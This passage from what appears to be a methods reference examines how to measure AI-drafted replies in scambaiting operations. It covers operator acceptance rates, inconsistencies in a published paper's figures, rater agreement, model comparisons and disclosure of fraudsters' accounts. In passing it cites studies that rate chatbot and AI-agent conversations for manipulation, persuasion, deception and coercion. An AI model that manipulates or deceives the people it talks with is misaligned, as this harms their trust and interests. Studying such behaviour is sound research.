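A language model applies the checklist by comparing the suggestion with what the human author wrote next. A suggestion that passes every check then goes through a final overall judgement. Two shortcuts can also lead to acceptance, one of which applies when a suggestion closely matches the opening of the author's text.

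In Margaret's drafts, "Thank you for your prompt response" would fail the checklist on style. The draft that promised to pay on Friday, when the operator wanted to refuse, would pass the first two stages and fail on intent. Edit distance wrongly ranks the style fault as the worse of the two, so the checklist is an improvement in that respect.

The checklist's predictions about individual suggestions are less reliable. Fang and colleagues tested it on about 1,200 suggestions that experts had marked for acceptance or rejection. When the strongest of three models applied the checklist, its answers matched the experts' 82 percent of the time. Raw agreement can be high by chance when most suggestions deserve the same answer. Corrected for this, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the figure was only 0.25.

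In the simulations, the checklist accepted 17.6 percent of GPT-5.1's suggestions when the model saw only the text so far, and 19.6 percent when it also saw the writer's earlier decisions. Real users of the same model accepted 18.6 and 21.6 percent in the same two conditions. Although these rates are close, a checklist can match the users' overall rate while accepting different suggestions than they would. The checklist is more useful for sorting rejected drafts by cause than as a substitute for an operator.

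### A closer look at the 69 percent

The best-known acceptance rate for scambaiting needs the same scrutiny. The exact figure is 1,905 unchanged drafts out of 2,760, or 69.02 percent.

The 2,760 is also the total number of messages the defending side sent in the 34 days of editing, so it includes 773 opening messages that operators could not edit and would exclude any draft an operator discarded without replying. By this reference's own calculation, if all 773 opening messages counted as accepted, operators accepted 1,132 of the remaining 1,987 drafts, or 57 percent. Nearly half of the opening messages went to fraudsters who never answered, so operators had no drafted reply to judge in those conversations.

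The other published figures do not all fit the headline either:

| Published figure | Share of drafts sent unchanged that it implies |
|---|---|
| 1,905 of 2,760 drafts accepted | 69.0% |
| Median edit distance of zero | At least 50% |
| Acceptance by message length | At most 66.5% |
| Statement that operators adopted "fewer than half" without change | Below 50% |
| Acceptance of 51.5% in successful conversations and 33.2% in unsuccessful ones | Between 33.2% and 51.5% |
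| Sizes of the edits | 41.8% |

The last row comes from four groups. Operators changed up to five characters in 35.5 percent of drafts, 6 to 20 in 10.1 percent, 21 to 50 in 2.1 percent, and more than 50 in 10.5 percent. In total, they edited 58.2 percent of drafts and left 41.8 percent unchanged. The group with the smallest edits cannot include the unchanged drafts, because a group containing all of them would be at least 69 percent of the total.

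The acceptance rates for successful and unsuccessful conversations, 51.5% and 33.2%, are also inconsistent with an overall rate of 69%. Their weighted average must lie between them, however many drafts come from each group.

The 41.8 percent also doesn't look like an addition error. Siadati and colleagues report the share of smallest edits in successful conversations (22.7 percent) and unsuccessful ones (46.9 percent). For the overall share to be 35.5 percent, about 47 percent of the drafts must have come from successful conversations. Applying the same weighting to 51.5 percent for successful conversations and 33.2 percent for unsuccessful ones gives 41.8 percent again. These figures agree so closely that they probably came from one analysis and the headline figure from another.

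The median edit distance of zero supports the headline figure, though, because it means operators left at least half of the drafts unchanged. Perhaps about 27 percent of the drafts differed from the sent message by a few characters, such as line breaks or trailing spaces, that one count ignored and the other did not. That would reconcile most of the figures, but only the message log could confirm this guess.

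The choice also affects whether Siadati and colleagues are right to conclude that most edits were minor. Their conclusion holds if operators edited 58.2 percent of the drafts, since more than half of those edits were of five characters or fewer. If operators edited only 31 percent, as the headline rate implies, almost three-quarters of the edits were of more than five characters.

#### Length and edit size

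Acceptance varied enormously with the length of the message:

| Length in characters | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 0.41% |
| 51 to 200 | 72.83% |
| 201 to 500 | 49.25% |
| More than 500 | 2.08% |

These rates limit how high the overall acceptance rate can be. A rate of 0.41 percent requires at least 241 short messages, because one acceptance among fewer would round to a higher percentage. Even if all the remaining messages had been in the group with the highest acceptance rate, the overall rate could not have passed 66.5 percent.

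Siadati and colleagues suggest that the short drafts were less useful or harder to fit to what operators wanted. Even so, it is odd that operators almost never accepted short messages, since these contain the least to object to. If the researchers measured the length of the sent message instead of the draft, the short group may consist mostly of replies that operators had cut down or typed themselves.

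The 2 percent acceptance rate for drafts above 500 characters is also puzzling. Over the whole deployment, opening messages that got no answer averaged 551 characters. If many openings in those 34 days were that long and counted as accepted, the rate should be far higher. The researchers may have left openings out of this comparison, or the openings in that period may have been shorter. Until that is clear, the table is weak evidence that a model should write medium-length drafts.

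The reported edit distances don't match the formula given for them. Siadati and colleagues report a mean of 14.4 characters and a median of zero, and their formula divides by the number of edited messages. But every edited message has a distance of at least 1, so the median can be zero only if unedited drafts are included. If the mean also covers all 2,760 drafts, then by this report's calculation the mean among the 855 edited ones is about 46 characters. The defending side's messages averaged 152 characters over the deployment, so a typical correction probably changed much more of the message than 14.4 suggests.

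Siadati and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 10 September 2025. Its public record showed no revision as of January 2026, and there appears to be no later version that settles these questions. Anyone who quotes the 69 percent figure should call it the reported rate and mention that other figures in the same paper imply 41.8 percent.

### What to publish with the rate

The paper would resolve most of these puzzles if it reported how many times operators took each possible action on a draft. Readers could then recompute the rate under a different definition without the messages, which a scambaiting operation will rarely want to release.

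For the invented ten-draft log, the whole statement would fit in a short paragraph:

The operator reviewed 9 drafts one at a time and could edit, replace or refuse each. She sent 3 unchanged (33 percent), edited 3, replaced 1 with her own reply, asked for a new version of 1, and ended the conversation after reading 1. We excluded 1 opening message, which she could not edit. We counted any change as an edit, except changes to line breaks, trailing spaces and signatures. The median edit distance among the 3 edited drafts was 3 characters.

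A report on a real deployment should also give its dates, the model and prompt versions, the number of operators and conversations, the typical draft length and the number of replies sent unread. It should include counts for each operator, because one person's habits can change the total. In the study of clinic notes, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 percent for one doctor to 69.3 percent for another.

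## How precise the rate is and whether operators agree

Doctors edited their clinic notes so differently that a clinic testing the software with only one doctor could have judged it excellent or useless, depending on the doctor. A scambaiting team with only a few operators runs the same risk, even if it collects thousands of drafts.

### Why 2,760 drafts count for fewer

For an acceptance rate *p* from *n* independent drafts, the usual margin of error is

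1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

Operators accepted 69 percent of 2,760 drafts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. If the team repeated the deployment many times and computed a new interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The drafts are not independent. Those in one conversation share a fraudster, a persona and a thread, so if the model gets the persona's age wrong in one reply, it may repeat the mistake in the next. An operator's habits also affect all her decisions. For example, if she dislikes exclamation marks, she deletes them from every draft.

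Survey researchers handle this with the design effect, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies to texts that come in groups:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the mean number of drafts per group, and *r* is the correlation between decisions within a group. *r* is 0 if decisions in the same group are no more alike than decisions in different groups, and 1 if all decisions in a group are the same. Dividing the number of drafts by the design effect gives the number of independent drafts that would estimate the rate equally precisely. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

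| Grouping | *m* | *r* | Design effect | Equivalent independent drafts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 | 2,760 | ±1.7 points |
| 773 conversations | 3.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | About 1,800 | ±2.1 points |
| 3 operators | 920 | 0.05 | 47 | About 59 | ±12 points |

Both values of *r* are assumptions, and so is the number of operators, because Siadati and colleagues report neither. (The ten identities in their data are personas.)

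At this acceptance rate, a correlation of 0.05 means that operators' personal rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points, as they would if three operators accepted 59, 69 and 79 percent of their drafts. Real differences can be much larger. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied customer service agents at Alibaba who could send, edit or ignore a model's suggestions. Of the agents with access, 17.9 percent never used a suggestion and 6.2 percent used one in every chat. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, clinicians used 20 percent of drafts on average, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Using the drafts was optional in both places, which probably widened the gaps, but 0.05 is still not a pessimistic guess.

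Operators' acceptance rates may differ partly because they handle different kinds of work. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that the median share of words changed was 8.3 percent in family practice and 34.4 percent in otolaryngology. Similarly, a scambaiter who gets all the suspicious fraudsters will look strict. Assigning conversations at random prevents this.

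### More operators, not more drafts

If the same three operators reviewed another 2,760 drafts, the margin of error would stay at about 12 points, because their decisions can never give more precision than 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 independent ones, however many drafts they review. If ten operators shared the original 2,760 drafts instead, the margin would fall to 6.6 points.

Even a 12-point margin is too narrow for three operators, because the multiplier 1.96 is meant for large samples. Anglin's simulations show that accurate intervals also need a larger multiplier, based on the number of groups minus one. For three operators it is 4.30, which widens the margin to 26 points. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard grouped methods. A scambaiting team with three operators would do better to publish each operator's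 rate than to rely on any interval.

Whether to group by operator depends on the claim. A team that only wants to know how often its own three operators accept drafts, and expects to keep them, can use the margin for conversations. If it wants to predict what a new operator would do, it needs the wider margin from grouping by operator, because the three are a sample of possible operators. Most people who read a published acceptance rate want to predict what their own operators would do.

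The formula also understates the margin when a few conversations supply a large share of the drafts. Answered conversations in the five-month deployment ran from 2 to 206 messages. The cluster bootstrap works better for such uneven data. Software draws 773 conversations at random from the 773, allowing repeats, and computes the acceptance rate from all their drafts. It repeats this until it has 2,000 rates, and the middle 95 percent of them form the interval.

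An analysis that ignores which conversation each turn came from can produce false findings. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) looked for signs of manipulation in 202 conversations between people and chatbots. Treating every turn as independent produced 81 significant associations, but 34 of them disappeared once the analysis accounted for turns coming from the same conversation. In a separate set of conversations, 57 percent of the associations that passed the stricter test replicated, compared with 30 percent of those that failed it. Of about 30 recent papers Schessl surveyed, 26 made no such correction. Only five people took part in the 202 conversations, so grouping by person might have removed more of the findings.

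None of these margins accounts for disagreement about what to count, and the conflicting acceptance figures in the Siadati paper differ by up to 27 points.

### Double review

If operators' acceptance rates differ, double review can test whether they would treat the same draft differently. In double review, two operators judge the same drafts without seeing each other's decisions.

One operator works as usual, and her message goes to the fraudster. The software gives a second operator a random sample of the AI drafts she received, each with the thread as it stood at the time, and hides everything that came later, including the fraudster's answer. The second operator needs the same buttons as the first and should type out any edits, because it is easy to say that one would have changed a draft.

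Here is an invented result for 200 drafts:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| **A rejects** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | 150 | 50 | 200 |

"Rejects" covers every decision other than sending the draft unchanged. The two operators have similar acceptance rates, 80 and 75 percent, but they agree on only 150 of the 200 drafts, or 75 percent.

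Two operators who accept most drafts will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes as one of the most common agreement measures, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If A and B decided independently at their usual rates, both would accept 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 percent of drafts and both would reject 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 percent, so they would agree on 65 percent by chance. They actually agreed on 75 percent, which gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.29, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. James recommends reporting a confidence interval with kappa. For this table the interval runs from roughly 0.11 to 0.46, even if the 200 drafts are independent.

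It also helps to look at acceptances and rejections separately, as Anglin suggests. Between them, the two operators accepted drafts 310 times, and the other operator agreed in 260 of those cases, or 84 percent. They rejected drafts 90 times, and the other agreed in only 40 of those cases, or 44 percent, so more than half of the rejections were of drafts the other operator accepted.

Real agreement figures are similar to those in the invented table. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), two people rated each of 53 conversations between AI agents for persuasion, deception and coercion. On yes-or-no questions about the conversation, they agreed 68 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. When they checked whether software had labelled passages correctly, which is closer to reviewing a draft, they agreed 76 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.14.

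#### When kappa misleads

Kappa can fall when drafts get better. Suppose that with a better model, both operators accept 180 of 200 drafts, both reject 2, and each accepts 9 that the other rejects. Agreement rises to 91 percent, but chance agreement rises to almost 90 percent, so kappa drops to 0.13. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was exactly zero on some sets of items because one of the two reviewers had given every item the same answer.

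Some researchers use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to lopsided tables. For the first table above it gives 0.62, more than twice the kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that switching to AC1 changes the model of chance, so the two values measure different things and AC1 is not a corrected kappa. A team can avoid the argument over which to use by publishing the four counts, from which readers can compute either measure.

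### Disagreement when several replies would do

A fraudster's message has no single right reply, so some disagreement between operators is harmless. In *GrowLoop* (2026), a panel of experts rated replies from a chat system and was unanimous on only about half of them. The experts differed over style, what the user felt or wanted, and how far a reply should go, for example whether to offer advice. The paper therefore separates replies on which experts agree from those on which reasonable people differ, and does not require a single correct judgement for the second group.

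Applying this to the 200 drafts gives 130 that both operators would send, 20 that neither would, and 50 that only one would. The share of usable drafts is 65 percent if both operators must approve and 90 percent if one is enough.

Operators will probably disagree less often about some questions than others. The raters in *MEDAL* (2025), who checked chatbot conversations for faults, agreed more than 95 percent of the time on whether replies were unsafe or factually wrong, but less often on whether they were repetitive. So even one disagreement between scambaiters about whether a message is safe to send is worth investigating.

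Judging whether a reply sounds like Margaret is harder. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers rate 200 conversations about films. Only 12 percent of the variation in one person's ratings of "humanness" reflected differences between the conversations, compared with 30 percent for accuracy. Much of the rest arose because some raters were stricter than others. Averaging the ratings of about five people raised the figures to 41 and 69 percent. Both speakers were human, so the conversations differed little in humanness, but I would still not trust one operator's opinion of a persona.

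Reason codes help explain the remaining disagreements. Suppose operator A sends "Thank you for your prompt response" and operator B changes it because it is out of character for Margaret, the persona. If the instructions describe Margaret only as a retired school secretary, they are too vague, and a page of her writing would help. If B instead marks the draft as the wrong move because she wants Margaret to dither for two days before asking for the account, the operators disagree about tactics, and clearer instructions will not show which tactic is better.

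Careless review can also make operators' decisions differ. For example, operator B might correct a fee from $400 to $450 in a draft that operator A sent unchanged after three seconds. Accepted drafts have no reason code, so the log doesn't record why A left the fee alone. After both have decided, the software should show A the correction and ask whether she would now make it. If she says yes, she probably missed the error. If she often says no, the two operators disagree about what matters.

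High agreement does not prove quality either. James notes that tight deadlines can produce agreement for the wrong reasons. Two operators who rush through a queue will agree on many drafts that neither has read. Careful operators may also share a mistaken idea of what a fraudster finds convincing.

### Comparing two models fairly

To compare the acceptance rates of two models, the software should choose a model at random when a fraudster first answers and use it for the rest of that conversation. Every operator should work with both models about equally, without knowing which one wrote a draft. The number of drafts on screen and the editing rules must be the same for both.

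Both models also have to run at the same time. At Alibaba, agents sent more and more suggestions unchanged over the four weeks of the experiment, probably because they were getting used to the tool. If a team tested one model in March and another in April, the second could score higher for that reason alone. CHATTERBOX switched models halfway through its deployment, so its records could not be used to compare them fairly.

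Randomising the model for each draft would give more random assignments, but it answers a narrower question. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that randomising single turns measures the effect of a message given the conversation so far. Model B would often be continuing a conversation that model A had shaped. Keeping one model per conversation shows what happens when a team adopts that model, and the same assignment can later be used in a trial of task success.

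Using the same operators for both models makes the comparison much sharper. Take these invented rates, each based on many conversations:

| Operator | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 66% | +6 |
| 2 | 70% | 75% | +5 |
| 3 | 80% | 87% | +7 |

The operators' acceptance rates differ by about 20 points, but each comparison is between one person's two rates, so differences in strictness cancel out. The average difference is 6 points, with a margin of 2.5. If six different people had produced the same six rates, the margin would have been about 23 points, too wide for the comparison to be useful. *Who Gets Named* (2026) applies the same principle to prompts. Every model in that study answered the same prompts, so grouping by prompt made comparisons between models more precise, although it made the overall rates less precise.

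Comparing each operator's own acceptance rates removes differences in how strict operators are, but not differences in which drafts they prefer. If the three differences had been +20, +6 and −8, the average would still be 6 points, but the margin would be 35. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had this problem when three people rated emoji summaries that eight models had written for 290 sentences. Of the 28 pairs of models, 19 differed significantly when the analysis treated only the sentences as a sample, but none did when it treated the raters as a sample too. One model came first or last depending on which rater the researchers left out. A reliable ranking would have taken 27 raters with 290 sentences, and no number of sentences would have been enough with three raters.

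The analysis should follow the random assignment. Here the software assigned conversations, so the margin of error has to be based on variation between conversations, for example by resampling whole conversations separately for each model. A claim about operators in general also has to account for differences between operators. At Alibaba, Ni and colleagues assigned access by agent and grouped their results by agent, which was practical because they had 5,940 agents.

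Even with a fair assignment, a better model's overall acceptance rate could fall because it may keep fraudsters talking longer, and later drafts may be harder to write. Comparing only the first reply in each conversation avoids this problem but doesn't measure acceptance in later stages. The team can also report rates by stage.

The time needed to compare two models depends on how much their acceptance rates differ. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point difference, a team needs fewer than 70 answered conversations, which took about six days to collect in the Siadati deployment. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same probability takes about 1,000 conversations, or twelve weeks at the same pace. These estimates assume an acceptance rate near 69 percent, five reviewed drafts per answered conversation, a correlation of 0.2 within conversations, and operators who broadly agree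 about which model is better.

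## Measuring whether the conversation achieved its purpose

Suppose the grant fraudster answers Margaret on the fourth day and names a bank account for the fee. Her operator reports the account, and the bank closes it two weeks later. The conversation has exposed an account, taken up some of the fraudster's time and shut one of his payment channels. Any of these results could count as task success. The team should choose one before it sees the data, because a conversation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

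### Accounts, time or closures

An exposed account is the easiest outcome to observe because it appears in the thread, where software can find it. But it depends less directly on the draft than the operator's approval does, because the fraudster has to read the message, believe it and decide that Margaret is worth the risk.

A scammer's time matters because he could have spent it on a real victim. A phone call occupies him for as long as it lasts. In email or chat, the log shows when his messages arrived but not how long he worked on them. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from romance-scam operations, where workers handle dozens of conversations at once. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. A ten-day correspondence might take such a worker a few minutes of copying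 and pasting.

The real aim of an operation that reports accounts is to get them closed. In Satyam and colleagues' model, the fraudster has to replace each reported account at a cost, so enough reports can make a scam unprofitable. But the bank that closes an account may never tell the operator. Siadati and colleagues say that the account details went promptly to financial institutions, but they don't say how many accounts those institutions closed. Even when a closure is confirmed, the conversation may not have caused it, since a real victim could have reported the same account.

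Volunteers face the same difficulty. For *Beyond the Prank*, Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who bait technical-support scammers. Many care more about collecting and reporting evidence than about wasting the caller's time. Press reports describe scambaiters helping the police with large investigations, but the researchers acknowledge that the broader effect of scambaiting is hard to quantify.

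For most operations that report accounts, the exposed account is the best main outcome. It comes soon enough to be useful and depends on the fraudster's behaviour rather than the operator's opinion. The team can also record account closures when a bank confirms them.

### The disclosure rate

The disclosure rate is the share of conversations in which the adversary revealed the information sought:

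disclosure rate = (conversations with a disclosure ÷ conversations counted) × 100

In the five-month deployment, the defending side opened 2,638 conversations, and 466 of them (17.66 percent) exposed an account. The paper's abstract gives a rate of about 32 percent because it counts only answered conversations, although the paper's own formula divides by all conversations opened. Both measures are legitimate, but comparing one team's rate for all conversations with another team's rate for answered ones is badly misleading.

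| Conversations counted | Number | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All opened | 2,638 | 17.7% |
| Opened to an address probably still in use | About 1,960 | About 24% |
| Answered, as implied by the reported rate | 1,468 | 31.7% |
| Answered, as listed in the paper's table | 1,285 | 36.3% |

The second row is an estimate that leaves out half of the unanswered conversations, because about half of the addresses that never replied were already dead. The last two rows should match but don't, which matters for the comparison of modes below.

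The share of conversations answered, 48.7 percent (1,285 of 2,638), is a separate measure. It depends on the opening message and the quality of the address list, so a team could raise it by writing to new addresses sooner. Openings that got an answer averaged 226 characters, less than half the length of those that did not. Operators could not edit the openings, so these figures do not measure their review of drafts.

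To judge drafted replies, a team should therefore count answered conversations. Even then, some disclosures came too early for a drafted reply to have caused them. Of the 466 disclosures, 12.9 percent (about 60) came within two or three turns. If the opening message is turn one, as the minimum of two turns suggests, these fraudsters named an account before receiving a drafted reply to their first answer. A team can include these cases in its disclosure rate but should exclude them when testing whether good drafts lead to disclosures.

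#### Turns and days

Siadati and colleagues also count the turns (messages from either side) and the days between the start of a conversation and the disclosure. Disclosure took an average of 10.3 turns, with a median of 8. About one disclosure in five came within 24 hours, and the slowest took more than 120 days.

These averages cover only the conversations that succeeded, so a model's average improves if it fails in the conversations that would have succeeded slowly. Suppose model A exposes 30 accounts in 100 answered conversations, 20 of them after 2 days and 10 after 20 days, for an average of 8 days. If model B exposes the same 20 quick accounts but none of the 10 slow ones, its average is 2 days, and it looks four times as fast even though it exposed a third fewer accounts.

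A better measure is the share of all answered conversations that exposed an account by a certain day. In this example, both models have exposed 20 accounts per 100 conversations by day 7. By day 28, model A has exposed 30 and model B is still at 20.

Total conversation length is a poor substitute for either measure. In the deployment, successful conversations averaged 23.4 messages and unsuccessful ones 6.9, and Siadati and colleagues conclude that persistence drives success. But fraudsters disclosed an account after about ten turns on average, so more than half of a typical successful conversation seems to have taken place after the disclosure. A fraudster who has just sent his bank details has good reason to keep asking about the payment.

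### Did editing lead to more disclosures?

The deployment ran for 34 days with editing and 120 without. Siadati and colleagues' counts do not support their conclusion that limited human oversight gave "a small but measurable benefit".

The table below gives the disclosure rate in each mode. The last row, all of the margins, and the numbers of disclosures were calculated for this reference. The numbers of disclosures are derived from the published percentages and add up to the correct total of 466.

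| | No editing | Editing allowed | Difference with editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations opened | 1,865 | 773 | |
| Disclosures | 332 | 134 | |
| Rate among all conversations | 17.80% | 17.34% | −0.5 points (±3.2) |
| Rate among answered ones, as reported | 30.91% | 34.01% | +3.1 points (±5.4) |
| Rate among answered ones, recalculated | 37.3% | 34.0% | −3.3 points (±5.7) |

Across all conversations, the modes with and without editing did equally well. The reported benefit of editing appears only among the conversations that fraudsters answered, and it depends on how many they answered. The reported disclosure rate without editing is 30.91 percent, based on 332 disclosures. That rate requires 1,074 answered conversations, but the paper's table lists 891. With 891, the rate without editing rises to 37.3 percent, which makes editing worse by about as much as it was reported to be better.

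The 183 extra conversations may come from a loose definition of "answered". For this calculation, Siadati and colleagues describe answered conversations as those with "more than one message exchange". If the defending side wrote twice and got no reply, software could have counted the thread as answered because it contained more than one message. This is a guess, but the same 183 conversations also explain why the paper reports 1,170 unanswered conversations in one place while its table implies 1,353.

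Both counts give a gap of about 3 points with a standard error of about 3. Chance could easily produce either gap, so it hardly matters which count is right. Accounting for differences between operators and prompts would probably widen the margins of error. Detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80 percent probability would take around 8,000 answered conversations, or nearly two years at the pace of the editing weeks.

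The deployment provides no evidence that editing raised the disclosure rate, but a modest effect in either direction is still possible. Across all conversations, the data are compatible with anything from a 3.6-point decrease to a 2.7-point increase.

The number of successes is uncertain. Elsewhere the paper reports 509 successful conversations among 1,599 with several messages, and in another analysis only 33 among 1,285. The most credible total is 466 because it fits the published rates for both modes, but anyone with access to the database should recount the successes before using it.

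### Did editing make disclosures faster?

The evidence that editing speeds up disclosure looks stronger at first. Disclosures took an average of 3.8 days and 9.1 turns with editing, compared with 8.9 days and 10.8 turns without it.

However, the median time to disclosure was about the same, at 3.2 days with editing and 3.3 days across the whole deployment. The difference was in the slow cases, since 90 percent of disclosures came within 7.5 days with editing and within 25.3 days without it.

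Editing is only one possible reason for this. The modes ran at different times while the team was changing its prompts, so a better prompt could have had the same effect. The fraudsters may also have been running different scams. Their replies were not faster in the editing weeks, though, taking 32.1 hours on average compared with 24.1 hours in the other weeks.

#### When the observation stops too early

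A short observation window can also make disclosures look faster than they are. If a fraudster would have named his account on day 20 but the team stopped watching on day 10, the record contains no disclosure. The average time to disclosure then includes only the faster cases, so it is too low.

An invented case in which editing makes no difference shows how large this effect can be. Half of the fraudsters who disclose do so after 3 days and the other half after 20 days. The team opens conversations at a steady pace and stops observing on the last day of each mode.

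| | 34-day mode | 120-day mode |
|---|---|---|
| Quick disclosures recorded | 91% | 98% |
| Slow disclosures recorded | 41% | 83% |
| All disclosures recorded | 66% | 90% |
| Average time to disclosure | 8.3 days | 10.8 days |

In the shorter mode, the team records a disclosure that takes 20 days only if it opened the conversation in the first 14 days. The shorter mode therefore looks 2.5 days faster, although the fraudsters behaved identically. It also looks less successful, because a third of its disclosures are missing. If the same thing happened in the real deployment, editing's speed advantage was smaller than it seems, and its true disclosure rate was higher than the measured one.

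It is unclear whether this happened. Siadati and colleagues report that one fraudster in the editing mode was silent for 126.8 days before replying, although the mode lasted only 34 days. They may have followed those conversations for months after editing ended, in which case few slow disclosures are missing. Or the conversation may have begun earlier, without editing, and the fraudster's reply arrived during the editing weeks. In that case, some conversations belonged partly to both modes, so the comparison does not fully separate them.

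The message counts weakly support the second explanation. The paper's table lists 891 answered conversations that opened without editing, averaging 14.2 messages each, and 974 unanswered ones, which had at least an opening message. Together they should contain at least 13,600 messages, but the table assigns only 13,006 to that mode. The other 600 or so may have been sent after the switch to editing. However, the paper gives a lower average length elsewhere, and using that figure would eliminate the gap.

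A team can avoid these problems by following every conversation for the same number of days. Twenty-eight days is a reasonable choice for email, because only 5 percent of the answered conversations in the deployment had a longer silence before the fraudster wrote again. After a 34-day trial, the team would keep the last conversations running for another 28 days under the same rules before comparing the results. A conversation that the fraudster abandons still counts as a failure. If the team itself had to stop following some conversations early, it can use survival analysis, which estimates the rate from the conversations still under observation on each day.

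### What counts as a disclosure

A fraudster may reveal half an address, a false one or the same one he gave last week. The best illustration is *Puppeteer*, in which Charnsethikul, Crotty and colleagues paid volunteers to play scammers and gave each a fictional name, address and phone number. The "victim" was either GPT-3.5 with a fixed instruction or the Puppeteer system, which also uses a language model but tracks what the scammer has revealed and adjusts the instruction at every turn. Puppeteer tried to obtain the scammer's address and phone number.

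In a scenario about an Amazon order, 15 of 22 volunteers gave Puppeteer an address, compared with 12 of 22 for GPT-3.5 alone. These are the published extraction rates of 68 and 54 percent. There was also a scenario about a gift card:

| Volunteers who gave (of 22) | Amazon, GPT-3.5 | Amazon, Puppeteer | Gift card, GPT-3.5 | Gift card, Puppeteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any address | 12 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
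| A complete address | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| An address from the assigned profile | 9 | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| A phone number | 9 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

Puppeteer's advantage disappears if only complete addresses count. It obtained more partial ones, such as a city without a street. A city may be a useful lead for the police, but half a bank account number would be worthless to a bank. Puppeteer also obtained more true addresses, so whether it performed better depends on whether the team cares more about truth or completeness.

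With 22 people in each group, chance could also explain the gap between 68 and 54 percent, which has a standard error of about 15 points. Charnsethikul and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small. Their volunteers had no real account to protect and nothing to lose by being fooled, so neither rate predicts what a fraudster would do.

The kind of scam also limits comparisons between operations. Spokoyny and colleagues designed CHATTERBOX for fraudsters who befriend a target for weeks before mentioning money. Cryptocurrency addresses appeared in 2.9 percent of its conversations, after a median of 74 messages, and CashApp accounts in 3.7 percent, after a median of 70. The average conversation had only 44 messages, so most ended long before payment details usually appear.

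These percentages are far below the 36 percent of answered conversations that exposed an account in the email deployment, but the two systems target different scams. An advance-fee fraudster wants money quickly and has to name an account to get it. CHATTERBOX deliberately avoids such urgent scams, and its developers wanted to record how slow ones unfold. The developers also excluded conversations with fewer than ten turns, which makes the percentages higher than they would be among all answered conversations.

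In CHATTERBOX, 7.7 percent of conversations that moved to WhatsApp produced a cryptocurrency address. A fraudster who asks to move and then follows through is probably more committed than one who stops replying on the first platform, so this rate does not show that moving to WhatsApp causes disclosures.

#### Conversations, accounts and different accounts

One fraudster can reveal several accounts. CHATTERBOX's model encourages this, because the persona may claim that a payment method does not work so that the fraudster suggests another. The extra accounts are useful for an investigation, but a team that counted each account as a success could record three successes from one person. The disclosure rate should count each conversation once, with the number of different accounts reported beside it.

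Pitumpe and Rahmati's results from using Anansi with job scammers show how much the counts can differ. The system contacted 7,028 phone numbers and collected 471 cryptocurrency wallet addresses, 354 of them distinct, from 521 interactions. The researchers do not report how many conversations produced at least one address, so these figures do not give a disclosure rate.

An Anansi disclosure is also less directly connected to the drafted messages than one in an email thread. The scammer sends the target to a fake job website, where the target has to ask "customer support" for the wallet address. The person who discloses it may have read none of the earlier conversation, and may perhaps be answering a single direct question, so it is hard to attribute the disclosure to how persuasive the earlier replies were.

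### Checking that the account is real

Puppeteer's volunteers were told to use only their assigned details, but about one in five of the addresses and phone numbers they gave were invented. Charnsethikul and colleagues expect real fraudsters to be more deceptive, though they argue that false details still help because the same false address in two conversations may link both conversations to one gang.

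In the email deployment, a database flag marked messages that contained account information. Siadati and colleagues do not report checking the accounts with the banks or say how many were distinct. The 466 successes are therefore best understood as conversations in which a fraudster named an account, not as confirmed mule accounts.

A team can record each disclosure at several levels. The last column is invented and shows how quickly the number might fall:

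| Level | How the team checks it | Per 100 answered conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster named an account | Software looks for the format and an operator confirms it | 36 |
| The details are complete | The number has the right length and passes its built-in error check | 31 |
| The account is new to the team | Software compares it with earlier disclosures | 24 |
| The account is in use | A bank confirms it, or public records show payments | 15 |
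| The account is closed | The bank reports back | 4 |

The operator confirms each disclosure because software can mistake other numbers for one. If the fraudster writes, "Is your account still the one ending 4471?", he is repeating Margaret's invented details and has revealed none of his own. The last number in the table is a minimum because some banks will close an account without ever replying.

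Confirmation also protects innocent people. As Satyam and colleagues point out, some mules do not know that they are handling stolen money, because a fraudster recruited them with a job offer or a romance. A fraudster who suspects a trap could also name the account of somebody he dislikes. The report to the bank should therefore describe how the account came up in the conversation and let the bank decide what to do about it.

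Cryptocurrency wallets are easier to check because their transactions are public. Pitumpe and Rahmati looked up every address Anansi collected and found payments worth about $12.3 million, after leaving out apparent refunds and transfers between the collected wallets. The public record does not identify who paid, but it is strong evidence that the wallets worked.

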